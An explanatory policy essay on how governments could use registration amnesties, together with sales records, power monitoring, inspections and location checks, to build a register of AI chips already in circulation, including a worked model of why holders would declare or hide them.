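# Registration amnesties for AI chips that are already owned

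## What a registration amnesty is and why existing AI chips would need one

A registration amnesty is a limited period in which people who already own a regulated item can declare it to the authorities without being punished for specified past breaches. After the period ends, anyone who still holds an undeclared item faces a penalty. Governments have offered gun owners such amnesties many times. A government or treaty body could also use one to help build an official record of AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models, such as data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs).

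A chip register lists which chips exist, who holds them and where they are. Training the largest AI models takes thousands of specialised chips in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that this makes hardware easier to govern than data or algorithms, which people can copy and share. A regulator who knows where the chips are can check whether exported chips stayed in the country they went to, or identify the companies able to train a frontier model.

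An amnesty for chips would work roughly as follows. A law names the chips it covers and opens a registration window of some weeks or months. Every person, company or public body that possesses these chips, lawfully or not, reports their type, number, serial numbers and location. In return, the authority promises not to punish certain past breaches, such as exporting chips without a licence. After the window closes, possessing an unregistered chip is itself an offence.

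The authority can then judge the result by the compliance rate, which is the number of items declared divided by the estimated number that holders should have declared. Chips are usually counted in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre GPU. If holders declare 70,000 of an estimated 100,000 H100-equivalents, the compliance rate is 70 per cent. If the authority can account for another 5,000, for example because police seized them, the undeclared remainder is 25,000. The accuracy of both figures depends on the estimate of the total.

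An amnesty forgives past conduct, whereas grandfathering lets holders keep what they own after the law restricts new purchases. A legislature could do either without the other. It could grandfather old chips without requiring anyone to declare them, or it could spare a smuggler from prosecution and still confiscate the smuggled chips. In a buyback, the state pays holders to give up their chips, whereas registration alone leaves the chips running where they are. A permanent voluntary-disclosure scheme lets offenders report themselves at any time, usually for a lighter penalty, so a hesitant holder loses little by waiting another year. An amnesty sets a deadline, after which holders who haven't come forward face a harsher penalty.

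### New chips and old chips

Registering chips that have not been made yet is mostly paperwork at a few companies. A 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk counted fewer than two dozen facilities able to produce advanced AI chips, and noted that manufacturers already tag each chip with a unique number that is relatively hard to remove. *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* (2024), by the research group Convergence Analysis, reported that Nvidia and AMD then held more than 95 per cent of the market for high-end AI chips, so the US government could enforce registration at manufacture by working with two or three vendors. Most other designers kept their chips and sold cloud access to them. Secret production of untraced "ghost chips" is a smaller worry. Sastry and colleagues concluded that building a factory to make them anywhere near the state of the art would be very difficult.

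None of this solves the problem of existing stock, the AI chips that companies have already sold or installed when the registration duty begins. The manufacturer's records show who first bought the chips, but a distributor may have since resold them, or a cloud company may have moved them to another country. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives the example of a facility in Singapore that acquires chips under a valid licence and then reroutes them.

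Even future resales are hard to follow across borders. Convergence Analysis found no US precedent for making two foreign organisations report a transfer between themselves. The US government would have to stretch its foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to certain goods made abroad with American technology, and threaten anyone who refused with removal from American supply chains. A new reporting duty would come too late for a resale that happened three years ago. When records no longer show who has the chips, the authority has to find them or persuade their current holders to come forward.

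Malaysia, which hosts many data centres, shows how little a government may know about the hardware in its country. On 1 December 2026 its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said he had asked the United States for a list of the companies importing Nvidia's AI chips, so that officials could create registry records and watch for onward shipments. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he told Parliament, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

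### Four kinds of holder

Whether holders would come forward depends on who they are. The easiest to register are lawful and willing holders, such as a large cloud company that bought its chips directly from Nvidia and has its invoices in order. Such a company has no violation to forgive, so it needs only a form and a deadline.

A lawful but wary holder has broken no rule but reasonably fears what registration might lead to. Sastry and colleagues warned that a regulator's collected reports on computing power would be a uniquely attractive target for commercial and state espionage. Convergence Analysis expected that registration would restrict nobody by itself but would make later measures, such as limits on an organisation's computing power, more feasible. Most Malaysian data-centre operators also have confidentiality agreements with their clients, the analyst Royce Tan said in The Straits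 Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). He wanted the government to make a secure and confidential reporting channel its immediate priority. A promise not to prosecute does little for these holders, who need a promise about how officials will use the information.

Holders who have broken export or customs law need an amnesty in the strict sense, because declaring their chips amounts to a confession. In March 2026, for example, the US Department of Justice charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. A holder's legal risk also depends on which country's law was broken. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reported that when a Malaysian firm was alleged to have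 channelled Nvidia chips to Chinese users, Johari at first saw no ground for an investigation. He could not see what law would apply if the firm had bought the GPUs for its own data centres. Later that month he said that agencies were carrying out checks. A company can therefore be exposed under American law but have little to fear, or little to gain from an amnesty, under the law of the country where its chips are.

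The last group is governments that hide their own chips. Immunity from criminal charges is irrelevant to them because they answer to other governments, not to a prosecutor. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, treated this as a central danger. He imagined a treaty under which states report their cutting-edge AI chips to an international organisation, with locations and unique identifiers. He wanted inspectors to detect two main violations, one of which was possessing many such chips at undeclared sites.

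### From a ledger of sales to a census

The earliest proposals for a chip register addressed problems other than the chips already in circulation. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, a doctoral researcher at Harvard, proposed that AI chips store occasional snapshots of their work, which a developer could later show to an inspector as proof that a training run had followed the rules. This scheme would miss training on any chips the inspector didn't know the developer owned. *ohgood: a coordination body for compute governance*, a later plan for an organisation to run such a register, recounts that Shavit therefore called for a "chip-owner directory". Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald approached the subject through export enforcement in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, which the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published in October 2023.

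Sastry and colleagues drew on both works for their international AI chip registry. Producers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer to a ledger, which auditors would use to detect diversion and decide who was liable for it. The proposal covered "new cutting-edge AI chips", so the chain of custody would begin at the factory. Convergence Analysis described a national version in the same year. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls at the US Commerce Department, would register chips at manufacture and collect reports of transfers. The group thought BIS would need new funding to enforce such a policy.

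Several 2025 proposals were also forward-looking. *Superintelligence Strategy* would have sellers apply for a licence that identifies the chips, the recipient and any intended transfers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposed unique identifiers and a registry for state-of-the-art chips as the first phase of an agreement among allied states. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) would require owners and data-centre operators to register the chips they own and their locations, which would cover old chips as well as new ones. The paper rated the feasibility of such a registry as high and estimated that it would take under a year. Those estimates are plausible for setting up the database, but much less so for getting smugglers to register their chips.

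*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses a proposed security device, fitted to AI chips, that could prove to outsiders what a chip had done or block forbidden uses. The device would do nothing about the many powerful chips made without it, so Aarne and Petrie expect "some form of 'census'" of existing chips, which officials would compile from chip makers' records and any government registries. Some of those chips might then go back to be retrofitted with the device.

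Aarne and Petrie thought a census could reach very high coverage relatively easily, because a small number of multinational companies hold the vast majority of data-centre AI chips, in a limited number of large buildings, and already keep records for export control. Perfect coverage would be harder, because nobody could conclusively prove that a government had no secret data centre, and governments might pressure companies under their jurisdiction to falsify records. Still, Aarne and Petrie expected the unaccounted-for computing power to shrink until it was comparable with other marginal sources, such as gaming cards.

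The argument is persuasive for lawful and willing holders, who on this account have most of the chips, but weaker for the rest. Aarne and Petrie wrote of "widespread illegal smuggling" after the United States tightened its chip rules in October 2023, and a chip maker's sales records are least informative about smuggled chips. They also favoured a low threshold for registration, partly because a register would make it easier to extend further oversight to the chips later. That is sensible policy, but the prospect of further oversight is the reason a wary holder would stay away. An amnesty would supplement a census by covering chips that the records miss, and to reach wary holders it would have to limit what the state may do with a declaration.

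### The legal position in late 2026

The United States briefly had a reporting requirement that covered existing hardware. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies that "acquire, develop, or possess a potential large-scale computing cluster" to tell the federal government that the cluster existed, where it was and how much total computing power it had. The word "possess" meant that the requirement included machines already installed. But the order did not require companies to list individual chips and their owners. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

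At the start of December 2026, neither the United States nor Malaysia had a law creating a register of existing AI chips. The nearest American measure was the Chip Security Act, a bill against the diversion of exported chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. inks bill to force geo-tracking tech*, the version Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 would have let the Commerce Secretary verify the ownership and location of controlled chips after export and keep a central registry of their locations and end-users. In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach a version to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* describes that version as requiring location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad, and does not mention a central registry. Both versions concern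 exports, so neither would cover chips in American data centres.

A US export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 can also apply to some existing chips. It requires a licence when a data centre anywhere in the world provides companies headquartered in China and certain other countries with more than a set amount of computing power, equal to roughly 760 H100s. Chips already installed abroad can come under the requirement if the data centre starts to use them that way, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explained. A lawful holder can therefore breach the rule without moving any chips. Data centres that already served such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence. This resembles a registration window, but it gives companies time to seek permission for newly restricted business and does not forgive past violations. The rule does create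 some records, because US-headquartered recipients in five countries are exempt from a separate licence requirement on shipments but must report monthly instead, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

Malaysia was preparing a disclosure law. Johari said in November 2026 that data centres would have to report their electricity consumption and how many GPUs they import, and that the duty would cover only GPUs subject to US export controls. The government expected to put a data-centre bill before Parliament in 2027. Its digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, took roughly the opposite approach to an amnesty for past breaches, promising "appropriate action" wherever the authorities established a violation.

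Nobody seems to have published a proposal for an AI-chip amnesty under that name. Draft treaties would require states to account for existing chips quickly; *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) allows 120 days for a register of chip clusters. But the notes to one such draft, *Article V Chip Consolidation* from If Anyone Builds It, rely on compulsory reporting, sales records and police investigation to trace privately owned chips, and offer no pardon to a holder who comes forward. The idea of a chip amnesty therefore combines these register proposals with experience from other fields, especially firearms, where governments have asked people to declare things they had reason to hide.

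## What authorities can find out about existing chips without the holders' help

Before an amnesty opens, the authority needs its own estimate of how many chips exist, so that it can calculate a compliance rate, and a way to find hidden chips, so that its threat to punish late holders is credible. Chip makers, customs offices, power companies and informants can supply much of the information for both. This information is good for large data centres and poor for small groups of chips, and it becomes less reliable each time the chips change hands.

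### How many chips there are and who owns them

The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the computing power behind AI. In January 2026 it published a database of chip sales that put the world's AI computing capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. This hardware would need over 10 gigawatts of electricity, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The total is approximate because Epoch had to work from financial reports and analysts' estimates.

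Ownership is very concentrated. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, which builds on the sales data, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Google alone has about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total. Those figures imply a world total of about 20 million, of which up to 6 million belong to everyone else. An authority could easily contact the five companies, but it would then have to trace the remaining hardware across smaller cloud companies, universities, governments and other owners around the world.

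The owner of a chip is often not its user. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, but it rents its computing power, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave. A register of holders would list most of that hardware under the owners' names. An authority that wants to know who can train a frontier model would also need the rental contracts.

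Measuring chips in H100-equivalents also hides some detail. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* defines a chip's H100-equivalent as its rated speed at 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of an H100, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. A chip rated at half that speed counts as 0.5, even if it has more memory or is better suited to some tasks. Epoch's ownership data leave out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which are few compared with Google's and Amazon's. H100-equivalents are fine for totals, but a register would have to record each chip's model and serial number.

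How long the chips stay in use is less certain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty with a 120-day deadline for registering chip clusters, puts their life at "typically only a few years". Owners may also sell or repair old chips. Most of the stock is new, which makes it easier to count. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later, so at most about 6 per cent of the later capacity could come from chips it had before 2024.

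### How many chips smugglers have moved

Estimates of smuggling are much weaker. The draft treaty puts the number of H100s smuggled into China at 100,000 to 1 million but gives no method. That would be 0.7 to 7 per cent of the world's capacity, based on Epoch's January figure. Public estimates of world capacity are too imprecise to confirm a number of this size by looking for a gap. Epoch's range for Google's TPUs alone is 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, a difference larger than the highest estimate of smuggled chips.

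*What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. The share for smuggled chips alone would be lower. A chip in a Malaysian data centre that a Chinese company rents over the internet may have a lawful owner with complete paperwork, and Malaysia could register it without an amnesty. A smuggled chip in Shanghai poses a different problem for a register, even if the same company uses both.

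Criminal cases provide firmer numbers, but only for chips that investigators noticed. In March 2026, the US Justice Department charged three people in a case involving $2.5 billion of AI chips, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. At the draft treaty's price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, or $31,000 each, that would buy about 80,000 H100s. This conversion is rough because newer chips cost more and are more powerful. Still, if the allegations are true, this one conspiracy was nearly as large as the low end of the estimate for all smuggling into China, so that low end seems too low.

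Smaller cases can also involve thousands of chips. In November 2026, prosecutors charged a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. If each server held eight chips, which is common, that would be about 7,300 chips. The same month, the US government said it had charged 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration over alleged semiconductor smuggling worth billions of dollars.

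The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, shows how slowly an authority can learn what happened to even a very large purchase. Grunewald wrote that Megaspeed bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. It is also suspected of smuggling some chips into China. Outlook India's *Megaspeed Was Investigated By US Agencies In 2024* gives the official chronology. US officials noticed suspicious activity in 2024. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and the next month Nvidia put the company on a "no sell" list. American export officers and Singaporean police later inspected the site and questioned Megaspeed's chief executive. In November 2026 the US agencies were still referring to "any criminal conduct that may have occurred", and Megaspeed announced an audit of its inventory to account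 for its restricted chips.

### Sales and customs records

A census would naturally start with sales records. Under the draft treaty, governments would collect several years of these records from chip makers, server manufacturers and distributors, then compare them with what holders declare. Its appendix rates sales records as very useful for finding domestic clusters of 1,000 H100-equivalents or more, but only somewhat useful for clusters of 100 or 16.

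The records are most useful for tracing the first sale. Nvidia sells many of its processors to companies that build them into servers, so its records may not show who bought the servers. Gigabyte, one of these companies, said that a server found in Shanghai with banned Nvidia chips had been shipped to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). An official who relied on Gigabyte's records would have looked for the server in Malaysia.

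In another case, serial numbers tied servers to their seller after reporters had found the servers, but did not help to find them. Dell sold 22 servers with Nvidia H800 chips to Aperia Cloud Services, a Singapore company, and Bloomberg News reported that they ended up with a company in Shanghai. Its reporters used documents submitted to Chinese authorities and checked the servers' serial numbers with someone familiar with Dell's sale. Business Today's *Nvidia's banned H800, H100 and H200 chips found at Shanghai AI facility* says that it is still unclear how the servers got there and that Aperia has denied wrongdoing.

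Customs records can reveal purchases that a manufacturer doesn't know about or doesn't report. Nvidia says it cut Megaspeed off in 2025, but Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips afterwards (Stanciuc 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). If Nvidia's account is correct, other sellers supplied them. Authorities still have to convert a dollar figure into a number of chips, and the result depends on the price they assume. Customs records also contain only what importers and exporters declared.

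Buyers' records can fill some of these gaps. The Shanghai investigation depended on them, and *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) reported on purchases by universities that were not supposed to get the chips. But a foreign regulator has no right to see such records and cannot count on journalists finding them.

The draft treaty offers a more hopeful argument about governments, which is that even a classified project probably bought its chips through a traceable channel at some point, so they should appear somewhere in the world's sales records. That seems right for imported chips, but less convincing for chips that a country makes itself, given Aarne and Petrie's worry about falsified company records.

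### Electricity, satellite images and inspections

Chips in use need power and give off heat. One H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before counting cooling and other equipment. A site of that size requires large transmission lines, which are visible even in public satellite images. The draft treaty would send inspectors to all sites with unusually high power consumption, including aluminium smelters, to check that nobody had converted them into data centres.

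Smaller sites don't stand out in this way. Training BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). That averages 150 kilowatts, roughly the demand of 120 American homes. Ansari considers electricity monitoring ready for coarse detection, but warns that it cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulations, financial modelling or other heavy computing. No published study gives a false alarm rate for electricity monitoring, so an authority could not predict how many innocent businesses it would search.

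The electrical signal from a given amount of computing is also getting weaker. Epoch's figures for OpenAI work out at about 1.9 kilowatts per H100-equivalent at the end of 2023 and 1.1 kilowatts at the end of 2025. Because newer chips do more work per watt, an authority that relied on an old ratio of power to computing would underestimate a building's computing capacity.

Satellite images help most with large sites. According to the draft treaty, a facility with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents would probably occupy a lot of land and have electrical substations and a distinctive heat signature. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods, partly because they were looking for methods that would work against a government determined to conceal a violation. A satellite image of a building cannot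 show what is running inside it.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends that verifiers focus on tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites, so a verifier who looked only for giant buildings could miss a large project. The chip supply chain is narrow and easier to watch. This is good advice for chips that haven't been made yet, but authorities have to find existing chips before they can track them.

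Inspectors can establish whether a suspected building contains chips, and how many, by counting the hardware and comparing serial numbers. They can also install cameras to check that declared chips stay where they are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says this could be done immediately, without new technology. But inspectors need access to the building. American officers needed Singapore's cooperation to visit Megaspeed, even though they already knew the company's name.

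Access is harder still when the suspect is a government. Under the draft treaty, a country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, but each visit would need the consensus of an executive council that includes the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory. The draft also limits these visits to 20 per country per year, which might be enough for a few large sites but not for hundreds of small ones.

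### Informants

Many people help build and run a data centre, and most of them have no reason to protect the owner's secret. Electricians, cooling technicians, hardware sellers and AI researchers may all know that chips are there. Each of them adds to the risk a holder takes by not registering the chips.

The draft treaty rates whistleblowers as only somewhat useful to a government searching its own territory, but very useful to other countries trying to check on that government. Police at home can demand records and search premises, whereas a foreign verifier has few alternatives. Baker and colleagues like whistleblower programmes because they are simple and have precedents, but call their effectiveness unclear, since it depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. Interviews are also of uncertain value, because some people lie well. Intelligence agencies can work without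 the other country's consent, but outsiders find it hard to check their claims.

The draft treaty relies more on police work to find the small clusters that satellites and power meters miss. Officers could pose as buyers or sellers of AI chips, or watch the repair trade and the black market. These operations may find smugglers, but the cases they produce are a poor basis for estimating how many chips the police missed.

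On 20 May 2026 the US Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would create a whistleblower programme to encourage tips about chip smuggling, as NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026) reported. wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* lists the bill as "held at the desk", which means the House had received it but had neither voted on it nor sent it to a committee.

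### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

An authority could also get some chips to report where they are. In a ping-based location check, a server at a known place sends a message to a chip and times the reply. The chip signs the reply with a secret key, which tells the server which chip has answered. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers after *t* seconds can be no farther away than

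*d* = *ct* / 2,

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. The division by two is there because the signal has to go both ways. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometres, which rules out Shanghai. Several servers in different places can narrow the area.

A slow reply proves much less, because the network may be busy, and no reply proves almost nothing about where the chip is. The method is therefore well suited to confirming that a declared chip is still at its declared address, but poor at finding a chip whose holder doesn't want to be found. It also depends on the chip's key staying secret.

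Authorities cannot assume that an existing chip supports location checks. According to the draft treaty, makers could build location tracking on the security features of modern AI chips, but current chips lack the necessary firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware. Holders would have to install an update, and they could decline. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which considers evasion by governments, expected that reliable checks would need newly made chips or an extra processor fitted beside old ones. Location checks on existing chips could therefore soon cover companies that cooperate, but they would be much harder to enforce against a determined state.

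Nvidia has moved towards the cooperative version of chip tracking. Nvidia and other members of an industry group had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But Nvidia privately told Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, that the bill's tracking requirements were technically doable, according to an MIT Technology Review report summarised by Newsroom America. At the end of November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" customers (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software. Eastland reported that the software can track processors' locations for US government audits.

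The Chip Security Act would legally require some form of tracking. A House committee advanced it on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). The Senate included the bill in its version of the annual defence legislation. Congress had not yet voted on the final package in early December, though it has passed such legislation every year for half a century.

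The bill allows methods other than pings. An earlier text, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would also have accepted periodic inventories at the customer's site, or certificates from a US-headquartered company that keeps secure control of the chips. The committee's March 2026 version kept a choice of methods and left the Commerce Department to pick. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objected that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, which gives an operator time to prepare. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sensible. *The Chip Security Act*, by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, stresses that the bill may not be read as requiring a kill switch. The government might learn that a chip had moved, but it would still have to recover the chip physically.

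The March text would apply to some existing chips. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require tracking for covered chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. On that wording, an old chip in Singapore would need tracking when its owner sold it to another Singaporean company, but not if the owner kept it in the same building. Lawful resales would gradually reveal older chips to the authorities, but smuggled chips would stay hidden unless their holders brought them back into lawful trade.

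### How detection depends on size

According to the draft treaty, intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres with as few as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. The police and other domestic authorities would have to find smaller sites, and the draft sets out a timetable for them. The table combines those judgements with the power that the chips would draw at 700 watts each.

| H100-equivalents at one site | Power for the chips alone | Prospects of finding it | Target date for locating it |
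|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | Hard to hide | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | Probably traceable | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 700 kilowatts | Unclear | Day 10 |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | Difficult below this size | Day 100 |
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | Likely to be challenging | Year 2 |

These are informed guesses by people who want such an agreement, and no government has tested them with a search. The timetable also seems optimistic given these guesses. It requires authorities to have every cluster above 1,000 H100-equivalents under monitoring by day 10, but the draft describes their ability to find clusters of that size as "unclear".

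The weakness at the bottom of the table may be tolerable for a treaty about frontier AI. The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than developers used for models near the frontier in August 2025. By its calculation, 10,000 H100s could reach that limit in a little over a day, but 100 would need 117 days and 16 would need two years. The weakness matters more to an authority enforcing export law. If Aperia's 22 servers held eight chips each, they contained 176 chips, few enough to be hard to find but enough to be a serious matter for a prosecutor.

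A few very large sites hold most of the chips, but most sites are small. The draft treaty therefore expects governments to register most chips quickly but to take much longer to register most clusters. An authority could locate 95 per cent of a country's AI computing power without identifying most of the holders, and the amnesty would be aimed largely at those it had not identified.

### Working out what is missing

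Once the window closes, the authority can estimate how much remains hidden by subtraction:

*U* = *S* − *R* − *X* − *D*.

Here *S* is the number of chips sold into the country, *R* the number retired, *X* the number that owners resold or moved abroad, and *D* the number declared. *U* is the undeclared remainder. If police have seized any chips, the authority subtracts those too.

Sales records in a hypothetical country show that 200,000 H100-equivalents had entered it by the end of 2026: 8,000 by the end of 2021, 12,000 in 2022, 20,000 in 2023 and 160,000 from 2024 to 2026. The authority assumes that chips last four years, so it writes off the 20,000 sold by the end of 2022. It estimates that owners sent another 30,000 abroad. That leaves an existing stock of 150,000, of which holders declare 120,000.

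The authority isn't sure whether chips last three years, in which case 40,000 have gone out of use, or five, in which case only 8,000 have. Its estimate of resales abroad could also be wrong by 10,000 in either direction.

| | Best estimate | Lowest remainder | Highest remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold into the country | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Retired | 20,000 | 40,000 | 8,000 |
| Resold or moved abroad | 30,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 |
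| Existing stock | 150,000 | 120,000 | 172,000 |
| Declared | 120,000 | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| Undeclared remainder | 30,000 | 0 | 52,000 |
| Compliance rate | 80% | 100% | 70% |

The 120,000 declarations could mean either that every holder complied or that three in ten chips are still hidden. Uncertainty about useful life alone puts the remainder between 10,000 and 42,000, and uncertainty about resales alone puts it between 20,000 and 40,000. The range is wide because the remainder is a small difference between large numbers, so an error equal to 5 per cent of sales changes it by a third.

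The table also cannot account for smuggled chips. If smugglers brought in another 15,000 chips that never appeared in the country's sales records, the true remainder would be 45,000, but the calculation would still give 30,000. The country they came from would still have those 15,000 chips in its records. When nobody there could present them, officials might suspect local companies of hiding them.

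Countries could reduce this problem by pooling their records. A chip that leaves one country arrives in another, so a worldwide estimate doesn't need the resale term. In the example, that would narrow the range to between 10,000 and 42,000. The pooled figure would not show where the missing chips were.

Authorities could learn more by matching serial numbers than by subtracting one total from another. They would compare a list of chips sold with a list of chips declared, then ask the last known buyer of each chip missing from the second list for proof that it was resold or scrapped. The draft treaty would also count broken chips as working until officials certified their destruction, which would remove much of the guesswork about retirement from then on. This rule would not help with chips that were thrown away earlier, for example in 2024, by holders who kept no proof.

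On this evidence, Aarne and Petrie were reasonable to expect very high coverage from a census. But if the world total is 20 million H100-equivalents, even a register with 95 per cent of them would miss 1 million, enough for ten data centres of 100,000. Private owners would probably struggle to hide sites that large. Aarne and Petrie accepted that governments' chips would be harder to find, and the draft treaty warns that consolidating chips may not give enough assurance if a country deliberately undermines its own search. A census could therefore be nearly complete for companies and still leave rival governments unsure how many chips the others hold.

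## How a holder chooses between declaring and hiding

When a registration window opens, each holder will compare what its chips would be worth registered and unregistered. The chance of detection will affect that comparison, but so will the value of operating openly, the punishment for past breaches and the holder's fears about what officials might do with the register later.

### The two sums

Declaring is worth

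*Vd* − *R* − *qL* − (1 − *a*)*S*,

and hiding is worth

*Vh* − *K* − *p*(*F* + *S* + *Vh*).

The holder declares if the first sum is at least as large as the second. The table defines the symbols and gives invented figures for one holder. At about $31,000 per H100, $20 million of chips is roughly 640 H100s.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example ($ millions, except *a* and *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| *Vd* | Value of the chips to the holder once declared | 20 |
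| *Vh* | Value of the same chips if hidden | 14 |
| *R* | Cost of reporting | 0.2 |
| *qL* | Expected loss from later use of the register against the holder: its probability *q* times the loss *L* | 1 |
| *S* | Sanction for past breaches | 15 |
| *a* | Share of that sanction that the amnesty forgives | 0 to 1 |
| *K* | Cost of concealment | 1 |
| *p* | Chance of detection | 0.1 |
| *F* | Penalty for not declaring | 10 |

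Hidden chips are worth less than declared ones because their holder cannot advertise them to customers or ask the manufacturer for help. If the authority finds them, the holder pays both penalties and loses the chips. With a 10% chance of being found, hiding is worth 14 − 1 − 0.1 × (10 + 15 + 14) = 9.1.

If the authority forgives nothing, declaring is worth 20 − 0.2 − 1 − 15 = 3.8, so this holder hides. If it forgives the whole sanction of 15, declaring is worth 18.8, and the holder declares. Forgiving about 35 per cent of the sanction is enough to make declaring the better choice.

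Raising the penalty for not declaring is much less effective than forgiveness. To get the same holder to declare without any forgiveness, the authority would have to raise the penalty from $10 million to $63 million, three times what the chips are worth. When the chance of detection is one in ten, each extra dollar of penalty adds only ten cents to the expected cost of hiding, while each dollar of forgiveness takes a full dollar off the cost of declaring.

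With full forgiveness, this holder would declare even if detection were impossible, because hidden chips are worth only 13 after the cost of concealment. This result depends on the chips being worth more declared than hidden, and some holders may have customers who don't care whether the chips are registered. If the chips were worth 20 whether declared or hidden, and the expected loss from the register were 5 instead of 1, the holder would declare only if the chance of detection exceeded about 9 per cent.

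The result changes if the authority confiscates declared chips. *Vd* is then zero, and so is *qL*, since nothing is left on the register to use against the holder. Declaring is worth −0.2 even with full forgiveness, and the holder hides unless *p* exceeds about 0.34. An authority that wants smugglers to hand over their chips without compensation would therefore need to be more than three times as likely to find hidden chips as in the example.

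For a lawful but wary holder, forgiveness makes no difference, because *S* is already zero. Declaring is worth 19.8 − *qL* and hiding is worth 10.6, so this holder hides if it expects to lose more than $9.2 million by registering. A one-in-five chance of a $50 million loss, for example from leaked trade secrets or a later limit on computing power, would be enough.

These sums assume that the holder is risk-neutral, meaning that it treats a one-in-ten chance of losing $39 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $3.9 million. Many company directors would pay extra to avoid the gamble, especially if they risked prison, so they would declare on less generous terms. The sums also work poorly for governments, because a government's hidden chips may have a military value that nobody can price, and *F* is whatever other governments do when they find out.

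### How the size of the holding changes the choice

The chance of detection falls steeply as a site gets smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined how well each search method works at different site sizes. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks too large for its small building. At a site with 1,000, the cooling units resemble those on hospitals and supermarkets. A hundred fit in a 12-metre container, cooled by the kind of air-conditioning unit that 43 per cent of US commercial buildings have.

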